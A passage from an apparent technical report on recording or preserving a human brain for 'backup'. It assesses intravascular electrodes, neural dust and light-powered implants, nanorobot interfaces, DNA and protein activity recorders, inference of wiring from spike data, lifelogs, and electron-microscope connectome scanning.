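Vessels have a clear advantage when it comes to the immune response, because implants in brain tissue often provoke scarring. Landeira-Suquia and colleagues cite a study that found 63% fewer neurons close to the needles of one widely used type of implant. Inserting a device that stays inside the vessels kills no neurons, so its butcher number could be close to zero if it doesn't block the blood supply.

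### Connectors and removal

The Stentrode's early problems show how fragile even a few wires can be. Thielen and colleagues report that 40 to 60% of the electrodes in sheep had failed after four weeks, because wires broke or electrodes short-circuited against the metal stent. The animals' neck movements caused some of the breaks. The version implanted in people recorded stably for a year, so better engineering can clearly help.

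Billions of wires would also have to connect to something outside the brain. Even if their contacts were only 10 micrometres apart, the contacts would cover 0.8 square metres, about the area of a small table. A surgeon could not attach the wires one by one, so a machine would have to do it without breaking them or mixing them up.

A lifelong backup would probably need replacement devices, but nobody has shown how to remove the old ones safely. Llinás claimed that doctors could pull the wires out without harming the brain. That may be true soon after implantation, but tissue that later grows over a wire would hold it in place. Doctors can't remove today's stent-based implants, according to Landeira-Suquia and colleagues. The polymer wires proposed in 2005 would have degraded in the body, which suits a temporary medical implant but not a recorder that has to work for decades.

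### What shared wiring would relieve

Most of these wires would be unnecessary if many recording sites could take turns sending data along one cable, a technique called multiplexing. Llinás's design included a multiplexer, which he estimated would handle about a billion bits per second from a million wires. With a million sites per cable, 8,000 cables could serve 8 billion sites. If each cable were 50 micrometres wide, their combined cross-section would be about 0.16 square centimetres, small enough to divide among the brain's arteries.

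But the saving depends on reducing each site's signal to 1,000 bits per second. Sending the full voltage so that an outside computer could sort the spikes would take nearly 200,000 bits per second for each site, at the Neuralink N1's data rate. That would raise the number of cables to about 1.6 million, and they would have to be much thinner to fit.

Llinás's multiplexer is in the catheter, so every electrode still needs its own wire from there to the capillaries. To relieve the crowding in the smallest vessels, the electronics would have to be much closer to the neurons. Moving them closer would also shorten the path over which weak signals leak away and reduce the number of connectors outside the head.

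Sharing wires also brings back the problem of heat, because billions of amplifiers would again sit inside the brain, and the multiplexers would add heat of their own. A broken cable would cut off up to a million sites instead of one. The electronics for each group of sites would have to fit inside a vessel without blocking it, and no existing device comes close to doing that in a capillary.

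## Wireless implants, nanorobots and molecular recorders

A backup would not need billions of wires if each sensor could send its data through the tissue, or if each neuron could store a record of its own activity. Engineers have built wireless implants the size of a grain of salt that can record from mice for a year, and biologists have made mouse neurons store a record of weeks of their activity in protein. But the implants are too big to use by the billion, and the protein grows too slowly to capture spikes. The most ambitious design, which would put a robot at every synapse, has not been built.

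### Radio, ultrasound and light

A radio transmitter carries data by varying a wave. The range of frequencies the signal takes up is its bandwidth, and a transmitter with too little bandwidth has to make up for it with power. Marblestone and colleagues give the minimum power, before any losses in the tissue, as

P = kT × B × (2^(R/B) − 1)

where *R* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the bandwidth in hertz, and *kT* is the energy of random thermal motion, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

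Because *R/B* is an exponent, a small cut in bandwidth greatly increases the power needed. To send 100 billion bits per second, roughly the output of a mouse brain, a transmitter with a bandwidth of 4 gigahertz needs less than a milliwatt. At 3 gigahertz it needs about 140 milliwatts, several times what a mouse brain can tolerate as heat, and at 2 gigahertz it needs nearly 10 kilowatts.

A radio wave's frequency has to be higher than its bandwidth, so adding bandwidth eventually requires high frequencies, which water absorbs strongly. A human brain produces about 800 times as much data as this, so a single transmitter would need a bandwidth of a few terahertz, at frequencies that barely penetrate wet tissue.

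Sharing the work among many transmitters helps only if they are about a wavelength apart, so that they don't interfere with one another. In brain tissue, a 10-gigahertz radio wave is about 5 mm long, so a mouse brain has room for three or four such transmitters. Sound travels far more slowly than radio waves, so 10-megahertz ultrasound has a wavelength of only 0.15 mm, and more than 100,000 transmitters would fit by the same rule.

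Infrared light has plenty of bandwidth, and scattering could help separate the signals from two nearby implants. Light from each implant bounces through the tissue along different random paths, and a set of receivers could pick up the differences.

Both alternatives work best near the surface. Ultrasound at 10 megahertz loses about two thirds of its power in each centimetre of brain, so only about 1/2,000 of the power would reach the surface from the centre of a human brain. Bone absorbs ultrasound far more strongly, so the receivers would have to be under the skull.

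### Neural dust

*Neural Dust* (Seo, Carmena and colleagues, 2013) proposed scattering thousands of free-floating sensors, each 10 to 100 micrometres wide, through the brain. A device under the skull would send ultrasound into the tissue. Each sensor would contain a piezoelectric crystal, which turns vibration into electricity and back. The sensor would draw power from the ultrasound and change the echo according to the voltage of nearby neurons, and the device would read the echoes.

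Seo and colleagues calculated how much power a transmitter of one square millimetre could deliver to a sensor 100 micrometres wide at a depth of 2 mm. Ultrasound could deliver about 500,000 nanowatts, and radio only 0.04. An amplifier that can detect spikes needs at least 60 nanowatts, so radio falls short by a factor of more than 1,000. Part of ultrasound's advantage comes from US safety rules, which allow up to 72 times as much power per square centimetre for ultrasound as for radio.

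Making the sensors smaller is difficult. A sensor measures the difference in voltage between two points, and the closer together the points are, the smaller the difference. A smaller sensor therefore needs a quieter amplifier, which uses more power, but the sensor also collects less power. Larger sensors would not fit. If a backup used 8 billion cube-shaped sensors, each 100 micrometres wide, they would take up 8 litres, more than six times the volume of the brain. Cubes 10 micrometres wide would take up only 8 cubic centimetres, within the 1% of the brain's volume that Marblestone and colleagues allow.

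The 2013 proposal was a design study. In 2016, members of the team used a version a few millimetres long to record from a nerve and a muscle in anaesthetised rats, which is still far from recording single neurons deep in a brain.

### Implants powered by light

A team led from Cornell University has built a smaller device, the microscale optoelectronic tetherless electrode (MOTE). *Injectable wireless microdevices*, a 2021 review, describes an early version that measured 330 by 80 by 30 micrometres. Red light from outside powers it. Its circuits amplify the neural signal and encode it in the timing of infrared flashes, which a detector outside the brain picks up. Researchers implant a MOTE by pushing it out of a fine glass pipette, and its sharp edges cut through the membrane around the brain.

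In November 2025, the team reported that MOTEs had recorded brain activity in living mice for more than a year, according to ScienceBlog's *Micro Implant Listens To A Mouse Brain All Year*. This is the best evidence so far that a tiny wireless recorder can last in a brain. But each early MOTE took up about 0.8 billionths of a litre, so 8 billion would fill more than six litres.

Surgeons could not insert billions of devices one at a time, either. Marblestone and colleagues suggested in 2013 that immune cells might carry microchips into the brain, because some of these cells can cross the blood-brain barrier. Yadav, Lee and colleagues have since done this in mice (*A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation*, 2025). They made solar cells 10 micrometres wide and about 0.2 micrometres thick, and chemically bonded them to monocytes, white blood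 cells that travel to inflamed tissue.

The researchers inflamed a small region deep in each mouse's brain and injected two million of these hybrids into a vein. Three days later, about 14,000 of the devices were in the brain. Almost none arrived when either the cells or the inflammation was missing. When the researchers shone near-infrared light on the head, neurons around the inflamed region became more active, and the effect faded within a few tens of micrometres.

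These devices are small enough for a backup, since 8 billion would take up about 0.13 cubic centimetres, but they stimulate neurons and can't record from them. Yadav and colleagues hope to add sensors and transistors that run on the same power supply, which is very weak. Behind a whole mouse brain and skull, one device produced about half a billionth of a watt, less than 1% of the minimum for a spike-detecting amplifier. The light powering it was already nearly half as intense as the level the researchers cite as safe for continuous use.

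Delivery would also have to improve greatly, because only 0.7% of the injected devices reached the brain. At that rate, a backup would require injecting more than a trillion hybrids, hundreds of times the number of monocytes in an adult's blood. The hybrids would also need some way to find healthy neurons, because inflaming the whole brain to attract them would be harmful.

### A robot at every synapse

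Martins, Angelica and colleagues (2019), in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, proposed a far more complete recorder. Their main aim was to connect living people to computers, not to back them up, but the system would collect almost everything a backup could use. It has three types of robot, which a doctor would inject into the bloodstream:

- **Endoneurobots**, each with a volume of 10 cubic micrometres, would enter all 86 billion neurons. Each would settle near the start of the axon, where most spikes begin.
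- **Synaptobots**, each of 0.5 cubic micrometres, would sit beside all 240 trillion or so synapses.
- **Gliabots**, the same size as endoneurobots, would enter glial cells, the brain's support cells, and help to relay data.

About a trillion transport robots would each make ten round trips, carrying 24 synaptobots into the neurons per trip. A network of optical fibres with a volume of 30 cubic centimetres would then carry the data to transmitters in or near the skull.

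The synaptobots would record the signals at each synapse and measure its size and shape by touching its surface with a tiny probe. The computer would then not have to infer the connections from the spikes, which is the main weakness of an activity record. Such a copy could in principle preserve much of the brain's structure even if the brain were destroyed.

Martins and colleagues estimate that the robots would send about 5.5 × 10¹⁶ bits per second, nearly 700 times the raw rate for recording each neuron once per millisecond. A year of this data would take up about 220 zettabytes, some 200 times as much as a compressed record of the spikes from an 80-year life. Much of the data would be repeated, because the same spike reaches thousands of synapses. The estimate also implies that the average synapse handles about 18 spikes per second, while the usual assumption is five.

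The space the robots need is harder to reduce. The synaptobots alone would occupy about 120 cubic centimetres. With the optical fibres, the system would take up about an eighth of the brain's volume, far above the 1% limit. Most of the system would be inside neurons, and nobody knows how thousands of machines in a neuron's branches would affect it.

Heat is an even more basic problem. Martins and colleagues suggest giving each synaptobot a computer that can do 100 million calculations per second. If the brain can shed about 95 watts of extra heat, each synaptobot's share is 0.4 trillionths of a watt, or 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per calculation at full speed. The physical minimum for erasing one bit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and an ordinary calculation erases many bits. The robots would therefore have to run their computers far below full speed or use reversible computing, a theoretical way to calculate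 without erasing bits.

No one has built any of these robots. The paper's pictures of them are artists' impressions, captioned as not showing actual designs. The robots would probably be made of diamond-like materials, assembled with atomic precision in a "nanofactory", which does not exist either. Ralph Merkle, who defined information-theoretic death, and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, one of the paper's authors, lead a collaboration that aims to build the first nanofactory. In 2019 Martins and colleagues thought the whole interface conceivable within 20 to 30 years. This forecast has little support because it depends on a manufacturing method that nobody has demonstrated.

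### Writing activity into DNA and RNA

In a molecular recorder, the cell itself makes a long molecule whose composition changes with the cell's activity. Researchers read the molecule later, so the recorder doesn't need to transmit anything. Marblestone and colleagues described one version, a "ticker tape", in which an enzyme copies a known strand of DNA, or transcribes it into RNA, and makes more mistakes when the neuron is active. After death, a sequencing machine reads the copy. Stretches with many mistakes mark periods of activity, and their position on the strand shows when these occurred. The timing would be imprecise because enzymes don't work at a perfectly steady speed.

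Researchers have since built recorders that edit a cell's DNA, for example with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, notes DNA's advantage as a durable store. But *Genetically encoded assembly recorder temporally resolves cellular history* (Yan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that editing is too slow to capture rapid events. Many DNA recorders can show the order of events but not when each happened.

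Sequencing also usually means breaking up the tissue. In a preserved brain, this would destroy the wiring and leave each neuron's history with no record of where that neuron had been.

### Protein chains and tree rings

Protein recorders store a cell's history inside the cell. In *Recording of cellular physiological histories along optically readable self-assembling protein chains*, Linghu, An and colleagues (2023) gave neurons genes for protein units that join into a chain. The neuron makes units with one chemical tag all the time, and units with a second tag only when a chosen gene switch is on, such as the switch for *Fos*, a gene that neurons turn on after strong activity. The chain grows at both ends, so its middle is the oldest part. After fixing the tissue, researchers stain the two tags in different colours and read the chain under an ordinary light microscope.

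Another 2023 recorder, iPAK4, uses dyes to mark known times along the chain. According to *Exploring the memory*, a 2024 review, researchers then measure how far each signal lies from these marks, which corrects for chains that grow at different speeds. But iPAK4 forms rigid fibres, and when Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Scalable and multiplexed recorders of gene regulation dynamics across weeks*, the fibres deformed neurons within three days. They designed CytoTape, a thin, flexible thread that can bend and keep growing once it is longer than the cell.

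For the largest recording, Zheng and colleagues used a virus to carry the genes into a mouse's brain and caused a seizure on day 10. They added a drug to the mouse's drinking water for three days to mark the time on each thread. On day 18 they fixed the brain and read the history of *Fos* activity in 14,123 neurons. In separate tests, mice with CytoTape throughout the hippocampus learned and remembered normally.

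Yan and colleagues built a recorder called GEMINI, a compact particle that stores events in layers as it grows, like the rings of a tree. In cultured cells, about three quarters of the particles gave the time of an event to within an hour. Timing events was harder in the mouse brain, where the researchers could distinguish seizures a day apart by averaging many particles. They say that accurately mapping the histories of individual neurons is not yet possible.

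| Recorder | Finest timing shown | Longest recording |
|---|---|---|
| Linghu and colleagues' chain | A fraction of a day | Days to weeks |
| iPAK4 | About an hour, in cultured cells | About a day |
| CytoTape | 30 minutes in kidney cells; hours in neurons | 21 days in cultured neurons; 18 days in a mouse |
| GEMINI | 15 minutes in kidney cells; about a day in a mouse brain | About 10 days, in cells implanted under a mouse's skin |

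Even 15 minutes is 450,000 times as long as a spike. These recorders detect the gene activity that follows strong stimulation, usually after a delay, rather than the spikes themselves. Faster chemistry could shorten the delay, but a recorder that relies on a cell making new protein will never show which of two neurons fired first.

A lifelong record would also run out of room. Eighty years is about 1,400 times as long as CytoTape's longest run, and the thread has to fit inside the neuron. GEMINI's particles gain volume at a steady rate, so their radius grows with the cube root of time and each new ring is thinner than the last. After 1,000 days, the radius would grow about a hundredth as fast as it did after one day.

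### A record that dies with the brain

A molecular record stays inside the neurons, so it can't serve as an off-site backup. A fire that destroys the brain would also destroy the record, and researchers have to remove and fix the tissue to read it.

It could, however, add information to a preserved brain. Researchers already read protein recorders in chemically fixed tissue, so the method should work in a brain preserved by fixation, provided the tags survive storage and the stains can still reach them. In addition to the wiring, researchers would see roughly which neurons had been strongly active in the last weeks of life. That might help identify the cells behind recent memories, since the 2012 experiment that revived a fear memory in mice also used *Fos* activity to tag cells.

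For now this would require a dying patient to accept gene therapy throughout the brain, weeks in advance, for a benefit that nobody has demonstrated. The patient would also have to trust that the growing protein would not harm the neurons it was meant to help preserve. The mouse results are reassuring, but they cover only a few weeks.

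## Whether a record of activity could rebuild a brain

Even if a recorder captured every spike in a person's brain for decades, someone would still have to reconstruct the brain from those spikes. Researchers can infer some connections in simulated networks from their spikes, and models trained on recordings from mice can predict how neurons will respond to new videos. But nobody has come close to inferring every synapse in a brain from its activity.

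### A person in one gigabyte

The most optimistic argument for backup needs much less than a full record. Wei Dai (2012), in *Neuroimaging as alternative/supplement to cryonics?*, suggested that people scan their brains periodically and keep the scans in several places, in the hope that a superintelligent AI could later reconstruct their minds. The calculation behind this came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who was trying to define a goal for an AI in exact mathematical terms. Its source is probably *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012). It runs as follows:

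1. About 10⁹ bits of genetic information, plus a recipe for simulating development, specify a newborn's brain.
2. People form long-term memories at 1 to 2 bits per second, which adds roughly another 10⁹ bits by adulthood.
3. With some margin, about 10¹⁰ bits might therefore specify an adult's brain. That is about one gigabyte.
4. Existing brain scanners can collect that much data.

Wei Dai later added that 10¹⁰ bits was only a rough lower bound, because scans contain noise and repeat themselves.

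The genetic step is doubtful. Identical twins start with nearly the same DNA but don't grow the same synapses, because chance and conditions in the womb also affect development. A person's genome might therefore specify a newborn's brain, but not the particular brain that person was born with.

The last step is weaker still, because a short description is different from a small set of measurements. Thirty-three yes-or-no answers can pick out any of eight billion people from a complete list, but without the list they give almost no information about the person. Likewise, 10¹⁰ bits could specify a brain only to someone who already knew a great deal about human brains, and only if they were the right bits. One commenter on Wei Dai's post objected that bits measured at random need not be the right ones.

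Today's scanners mostly collect the wrong data for rebuilding a brain. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, not spikes. Its scans commonly have a resolution of 3 mm, and a cube of brain that wide contains over a million neurons, at 50,000 per cubic millimetre. A gigabyte of these scans would therefore reveal very little about individual synapses.

An AI might try to make up for this by looking for the simplest model that fits the data. But *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warns that the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might mostly describe the laws of the universe, and so reveal nothing specific to that person.

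### What people remember and what synapses could store

The figure of 1 to 2 bits per second matches an estimate by Thomas Landauer at Bell Communications Research. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music. Minutes to days later, they took tests that could detect even a vague memory, such as multiple-choice questions. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into bits, and divided by the time spent studying. He got about two bits per second for every kind of material.

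The essay *How Complex Are Individual Differences?* lists some of his lifetime totals. Reading at 1.2 bits per second adds up to 1.8 billion bits over 70 years, and looking at pictures at 2.3 bits per second adds up to 3.4 billion. His central estimate, which allows for forgetting, was a net gain of 1.4 billion bits.

*On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound of 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, based on 10¹⁴ synapses with about 5 bits each. That is about 60 terabytes, or 50,000 times the figure of 10¹⁰ bits, and it leaves out the wiring. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a simple list of where each synapse leads would add 450 terabytes.

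Landauer measured how much people could later show they had learned, while the synapse count measures how many different physical states the brain could be in. Merkle points out that Landauer's tests left out skills such as riding a bicycle. Landauer himself titled a 1988 follow-up paper *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

Some of the extra capacity is surely redundant or much the same in everyone. The essay on individual differences notes that people usually recover well after surgeons remove or disconnect half of their brain to treat epilepsy. But it also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton as saying that a person has about 10¹⁴ synapses and lives for only about 10⁹ seconds. That is 100,000 synapses for every second of life, so two bits per second could not set them all. Hinton concludes that the brain must learn mostly from raw perception,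 which memory tests hardly examine.

Adding Landauer's two billion bits to a generic brain would also not work. If a memory consists of changes to specific synapses, the same changes would not reproduce it in a brain with different wiring. Two billion bits may be roughly enough to describe what someone would need to know the same facts as the original person, but an exact copy would need an amount much closer to the large figure.

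### Two circuits with the same record

Different circuits can produce the same activity. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) describes this as a common property of neurons. Two neurons with very different internal settings can behave identically on their own but respond differently to the same disturbance.

An invented example shows why this matters for backup. In each of two circuits, an output neuron receives signals from three neurons, A, B and R, and fires if they raise its voltage by at least 10 millivolts. In both circuits, a spike from A adds 12 millivolts and a spike from B adds 4. A spike from R adds 7 millivolts in circuit 1 but only 2 in circuit 2.

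| Neurons that fire together | Circuit 1 | Circuit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 mV, fires | 12 mV, fires |
| B | 4 mV, silent | 4 mV, silent |
| R | 7 mV, silent | 2 mV, silent |
| A and B | 16 mV, fires | 16 mV, fires |
| A and R | 19 mV, fires | 14 mV, fires |
| B and R | **11 mV, fires** | **6 mV, silent** |
| A, B and R | 23 mV, fires | 18 mV, fires |

The records differ only when B and R fire without A. For example, B might respond to the smell of floor polish and R to a certain song, and the output neuron might help the person recall a childhood classroom. If the smell and the song coincide about once a decade, a one-year recording has about a 90% chance of missing the coincidence. The rebuilt person might then have circuit 2 and never recall the classroom, and nothing in the record would reveal the mistake.

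Real neurons are noisier than this. Other inputs keep the output neuron's voltage moving up and down, so a spike from R would sometimes push it over the threshold, and more often in circuit 1. A long recording could therefore reveal the difference, but only if R fired often enough. The person could improve the record by revisiting old places, photographs and songs, but only for memories they thought to look for.

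An electrode inside the output neuron could measure the 7 or 2 millivolts the first time R fired alone. In a preserved brain, a microscope might show that the synapse was larger in circuit 1.

### When more data adds little

Recording for longer helps only if the new data differ from the old. If every pair of *n* measurements has the same correlation ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent measurements:

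n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If every pair of measurements has a correlation of 0.1, a thousand measurements give as much information as 9.9 independent ones, and a million give as much as just under 10. Decades of recordings from similar mornings would likewise add little.

Neurons are also highly redundant. *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity* (2025) reports that for each bit of information a neuron generated, 0.87 bits concerned its inputs. But the paper's model still predicted nearly the same output with most of those inputs removed. This redundancy makes activity easy to predict, but it also makes wiring hard to infer because many different sets of inputs explain the same spikes.

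Anders Sandberg gave an extreme case in 2010, quoted in the discussion of Wei Dai's post. A cryptographic random number generator follows a fixed rule, but an observer who sees only its output can't predict the next bit better than chance without an impossibly long record. A "mind" that always outputs 1 is trivial to reconstruct. Sandberg thought the useful question was how tightly a brain's behaviour limits the states it could be in. A record of spikes should limit those states much more than a record of behaviour does, but nobody knows how much more.

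### Inferring connections from spikes

Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, describe a way to tell direct connections from indirect ones. If neuron *j* connects directly to neuron *i*, a spike in *j* affects *i* within milliseconds. An effect that passes through other neurons is slower and more spread out. At high frequencies, where the fast effects dominate, the correlation between the two neurons is approximately

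C_ij ≈ V_ij C_jj + C_ii V_ji*

where *C_ij* is the correlation between the two neurons, *C_ii* and *C_jj* describe how each neuron's activity correlates with itself, *V_ij* is the direct effect of *j* on *i*, and *V_ji* is the effect in the other direction. The asterisk marks a complex conjugate, which reverses the direction of time. Because an effect always comes after its cause, the two directions can be separated.

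Wakhloo and Mizera simulated a network of 1,000 neurons, each with about 100 inputs. They recorded 200 of the neurons for 5.6 hours and reconstructed the connections among them. The method therefore doesn't require recording the whole network, and it reduces the risk of mistaking an input shared by two neurons for a connection between them.

An 80-year recording would contain about 125,000 such 5.6-hour periods, but learning changes the synapses, so averaging over years would blur old wiring with new. Neurons that rarely fire also provide less evidence. In 5.6 hours, a neuron that fires five times a second produces about 100,000 spikes, while one that fires 0.16 times a second produces about 3,200.

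Even a perfect estimate of *V* would not give the strength of the synapse, because *V* also depends on how readily the receiving neuron responds. A strong synapse onto a less excitable neuron can produce the same *V* as a weak synapse onto a more excitable one.

The method also assumes that the network is in a steady state, without large coordinated swings in activity. *Regime-dependent reconstruction of structural connectivity* (2026) reports that in simulated cultures of neurons, bursts that swept through the whole network were less informative about its wiring than the activity between bursts. Wakhloo and Mizera plan to apply their method to real recordings in a later paper.

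*SPIDER* (2026), which describes a method for working with incomplete recordings, cites a 2020 paper by Das and Fiete on networks with strong internal connections. They found that even with unlimited data from every cell, standard methods tend to infer connections between neurons that are highly correlated but unconnected. This happens when the statistical model doesn't exactly match how the neurons behave, and no model of a real brain matches exactly.

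### Models that predict what neurons will do

A backup might not need the exact wiring if a model could reproduce the brain's activity without it. In MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), the neuroscientist Randal Koene argues that it may often be enough to emulate the timing and patterns of spikes. His example is Ted Berger's work on an artificial hippocampus. But a backup would have to replace the whole brain, whereas an artificial hippocampus has to reproduce only one region's signals and relies on the rest of a living brain to supply its inputs and interpret its outputs.

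The most impressive models of this kind come from the visual cortex of mice. In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), Wang and colleagues recorded the activity of many neurons while mice watched videos, then trained an artificial neural network to predict the responses. The model needed little extra data to predict responses in a new mouse. It also predicted responses to kinds of images it hadn't been trained on, such as moving dots.

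The researchers then applied the model to a mouse from the MICrONS project, which had recorded neurons in about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and mapped the same tissue with an electron microscope. The model learned a set of numbers for each neuron from activity alone, and these helped predict the neuron's cell type, some features of its branches and which neurons it was likely to connect to.

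This is good evidence that activity carries information about anatomy. But the model predicted general tendencies, such as neurons with similar responses being more likely to connect, not individual synapses. Its success with new mice is also a mixed sign for backup. It worked quickly because mouse visual systems have so much in common, but a backup has to capture how individuals differ. The experiments didn't test whether the model had captured anything a particular mouse remembered.

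### Diaries, lifelogs and chatbots

Some people propose replacing brain recordings with a lifelog, a continuous record of someone's life, such as video, audio, messages and location. *Is cryonics necessary?* argues for an even cheaper version, in which people write down their memories and a future technician adds them to a generic human template, adjusted for the person's genes and development.

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion. Over 80 years of waking life, 10 bits per second adds up to about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ bits, or two gigabytes. That is slightly more than Christiano's estimate for a whole brain, but much of it would be repetition.

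*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the estimate of 10 bits counts only differences that affect the task, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit does not seem to apply to the unconscious control of movement. Video would capture some of the information the estimate leaves out, though a person's gait probably reveals little about their memories.

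In their Future of Humanity Institute report, Sandberg and Bostrom doubt that lifelogs could be enough to rebuild a brain. They estimate that a lifetime's recording would contain less than 2 × 10¹⁴ bits, while a rebuild would require finding at least 10¹⁴ synaptic strengths and their positions in the network. Writing would yield far less. Someone who typed 100 words a minute every waking moment of their life would produce about 22 gigabytes, according to the essay on individual differences.

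That essay is still optimistic because it argues that people differ much less than their complexity suggests. Twin studies attribute about half of the variation in human traits to genes, and personality tests and writings would fill in more. But the predictions it cites are modest. A small sample of Facebook posts predicted 13% of the variation in measured IQ and 9 to 17% of the variation in the main personality traits. Such data can show which people someone resembles, but they don't recover particular events in that person's life.

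Language models can already imitate people from records. In a 2024 study by Park and colleagues, models used transcripts of two-hour interviews to imitate about 1,000 people. On a standard social survey, the models matched people's answers 85% as well as those people matched their own answers two weeks later. That is a close match from two hours of conversation, but such a survey mostly covers opinions that people can easily put into words. Even a perfect imitation might not be the same person.

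A likeness can also contain things that were never in the original. One commenter on Wei Dai's post described an experiment that used brain scans to reconstruct what people were watching. The software built each picture by blending clips from YouTube, so text from an unrelated music video could appear in the result. Some viewers took the text for the subjects' subconscious thoughts. A chatbot imitating a person can likewise fill a gap with a plausible but false childhood memory, and the person's family may be unable to tell.

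Another commenter proposed a test in which the AI would leave out some known facts, such as the person's date of birth, and then ask the reconstructed person about them. Correct answers would be strong evidence if the AI could not have guessed them from the rest of the record. But the test works only for facts that somebody wrote down, so it can't check the private memories that a lifelog is most likely to miss.

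### Adding a record to a preserved brain

An activity record would be much more useful alongside a preserved brain. A human brain has more than 7 × 10²¹ possible one-way connections between pairs of neurons, and at most about 1 in 70 million of them exists. A map of the preserved brain's wiring would show which ones exist, so the software would no longer have to guess.

The record could in turn supply information that the map lacks. If a microscope revealed the approximate strength of a synapse, the recorded spikes could help determine how readily the receiving neuron responded. This would separate the two quantities that Wakhloo and Mizera's method combines. Consistent with this, neuroscientists in the 2024 survey gave higher odds of successful emulation when they assumed recordings from the same animal. The map would also include synapses that rarely affected firing, such as R's in the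 example above.

Technicians could also use the record to test their work. They could build a model from the map and half of the recording, then check whether it predicted the other half. An early model might have seizures because of small errors in the strength of its connections, and a record of healthy activity would help technicians find those errors. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that even a lifelog could serve as a "yardstick of normal function".

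If the preserved brain is damaged, a lifelog could fill some of the gaps in the person's memory. *The case for lifelogging as life extension* (Barnett, 2020) gives the example of someone who has lost some of their memories to Alzheimer's disease. Once revived, they could learn about their wedding from recordings made before the illness, much as a patient with amnesia learns about theirs from relatives. This would restore their knowledge of the wedding but not necessarily the experience of remembering it.

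## Scanning a preserved brain

Neuroscientists can already make a wiring diagram of a dead brain. They slice it, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and use software to follow each neuron from one image to the next. They have mapped whole fruit fly brains this way, but only about a millionth of a human brain. With today's equipment, imaging a whole human brain would take around 200,000 microscope-years, and correcting the software's mistakes would take people millions of years of work.

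### From tissue to connectome

Making a connectome takes six steps, starting with a fixed brain:

1. Cutting. Technicians cut the brain into slabs, often about 1 mm thick, so that chemicals can soak in.
2. Staining. They treat each slab with osmium or another heavy metal, which binds to the fats in cell membranes and makes them visible.
3. Imaging. A diamond knife cuts slices 30 to 100 nanometres thick, and an electron microscope photographs each one. Alternatively, an ion beam mills away 5 to 20 nanometres between photographs, as in the judging of the Brain Preservation Prize.
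4. Alignment. Software lines up neighbouring images and corrects for stretching and other distortions.
5. Tracing. A neural network works out which parts of each image belong to the same neuron, and marks the synapses.
6. Proofreading. People look for places where the software has split one neuron into pieces or merged two neurons into one.

The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap at a chemical synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, researchers therefore usually want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres wide. The thinnest axon is about five voxels across if each voxel is 10 nanometres wide, but with 50-nanometre voxels it would be only one voxel across, and software could hardly tell it from the axon beside it.

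Small errors add up because axons are so long. A 1 mm axon crosses 50,000 slices if each is 20 nanometres thick. If the software had a 1 in 50,000 chance of losing track of the axon at each slice, it would trace the whole axon only 37% of the time. It would almost never reach the end of a 10 cm axon. Missing slices are a major cause of errors, so a team scanning a human brain would have to cut millions of slices and lose very few.

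### Why the scan destroys the brain

Electrons can't pass through a whole brain, so an electron microscope can image only thin slices or freshly exposed surfaces. Exposing new surfaces by milling destroys each layer after one photograph. A team can instead collect slices on tape or silicon and photograph them again later, but nobody could reassemble them into living tissue. Anyone who chooses either kind of scan therefore gives up the chance of having their own brain repaired.

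X-rays penetrate much further. They can image several cubic millimetres of tissue at a resolution approaching 30 nanometres, but this usually requires a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. An Asia-Pacific collaboration called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with about ten synchrotrons. It has reached one cubic millimetre per minute, and at that speed a whole brain would take a little over two years. But its resolution is 300 nanometres, six times the width of the thinnest axons, so the images would show cells and long-distance fibre routes but not individual synapses.

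Finer X-ray images need higher doses of radiation, which eventually damage even dead tissue. In theory, X-rays could resolve details of roughly 10 nanometres in frozen tissue. Nobody has yet imaged a brain this way, but the method might one day suit brains that cryonics companies vitrified without fixation, because technicians would not have to warm them first.

No scanner for living people comes close to the resolution a connectome needs. A detailed MRI scan has voxels about 1 mm wide, which is 100,000 times too wide, so each contains 10¹⁵ voxels of the required size. Smaller voxels also give a weaker signal because they contain less water. Ordinary light microscopes blur anything smaller than about 250 nanometres, and light scatters in tissue. X-rays strong enough to show synapses would deliver far more than a lethal dose. A living brain also moves with every heartbeat. Repeated scans of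 a living brain therefore can't supply the structural information missing from a record of its activity.

### The largest maps so far

| Tissue | Volume | Neurons | Data | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 1986 | Under 0.001 mm³ | About 300 | Images traced by hand | 16 years |
| Female fruit fly brain, 2024 | Under 0.1 mm³ | 139,255 | 21 million images | Five years of proofreading by a large group |
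| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord, 2026 | A fraction of 1 mm³ | 166,000 | Millions of images | A decade-long project |
| Mouse visual cortex, 2025 | About 1 mm³ | About 100,000 | 1.6 petabytes | About 1,700 neurons fully proofread |
| Human temporal cortex, 2024 | 1.05 mm³ | About 16,000 | 1.4 petabytes | 104 cells proofread at first release |

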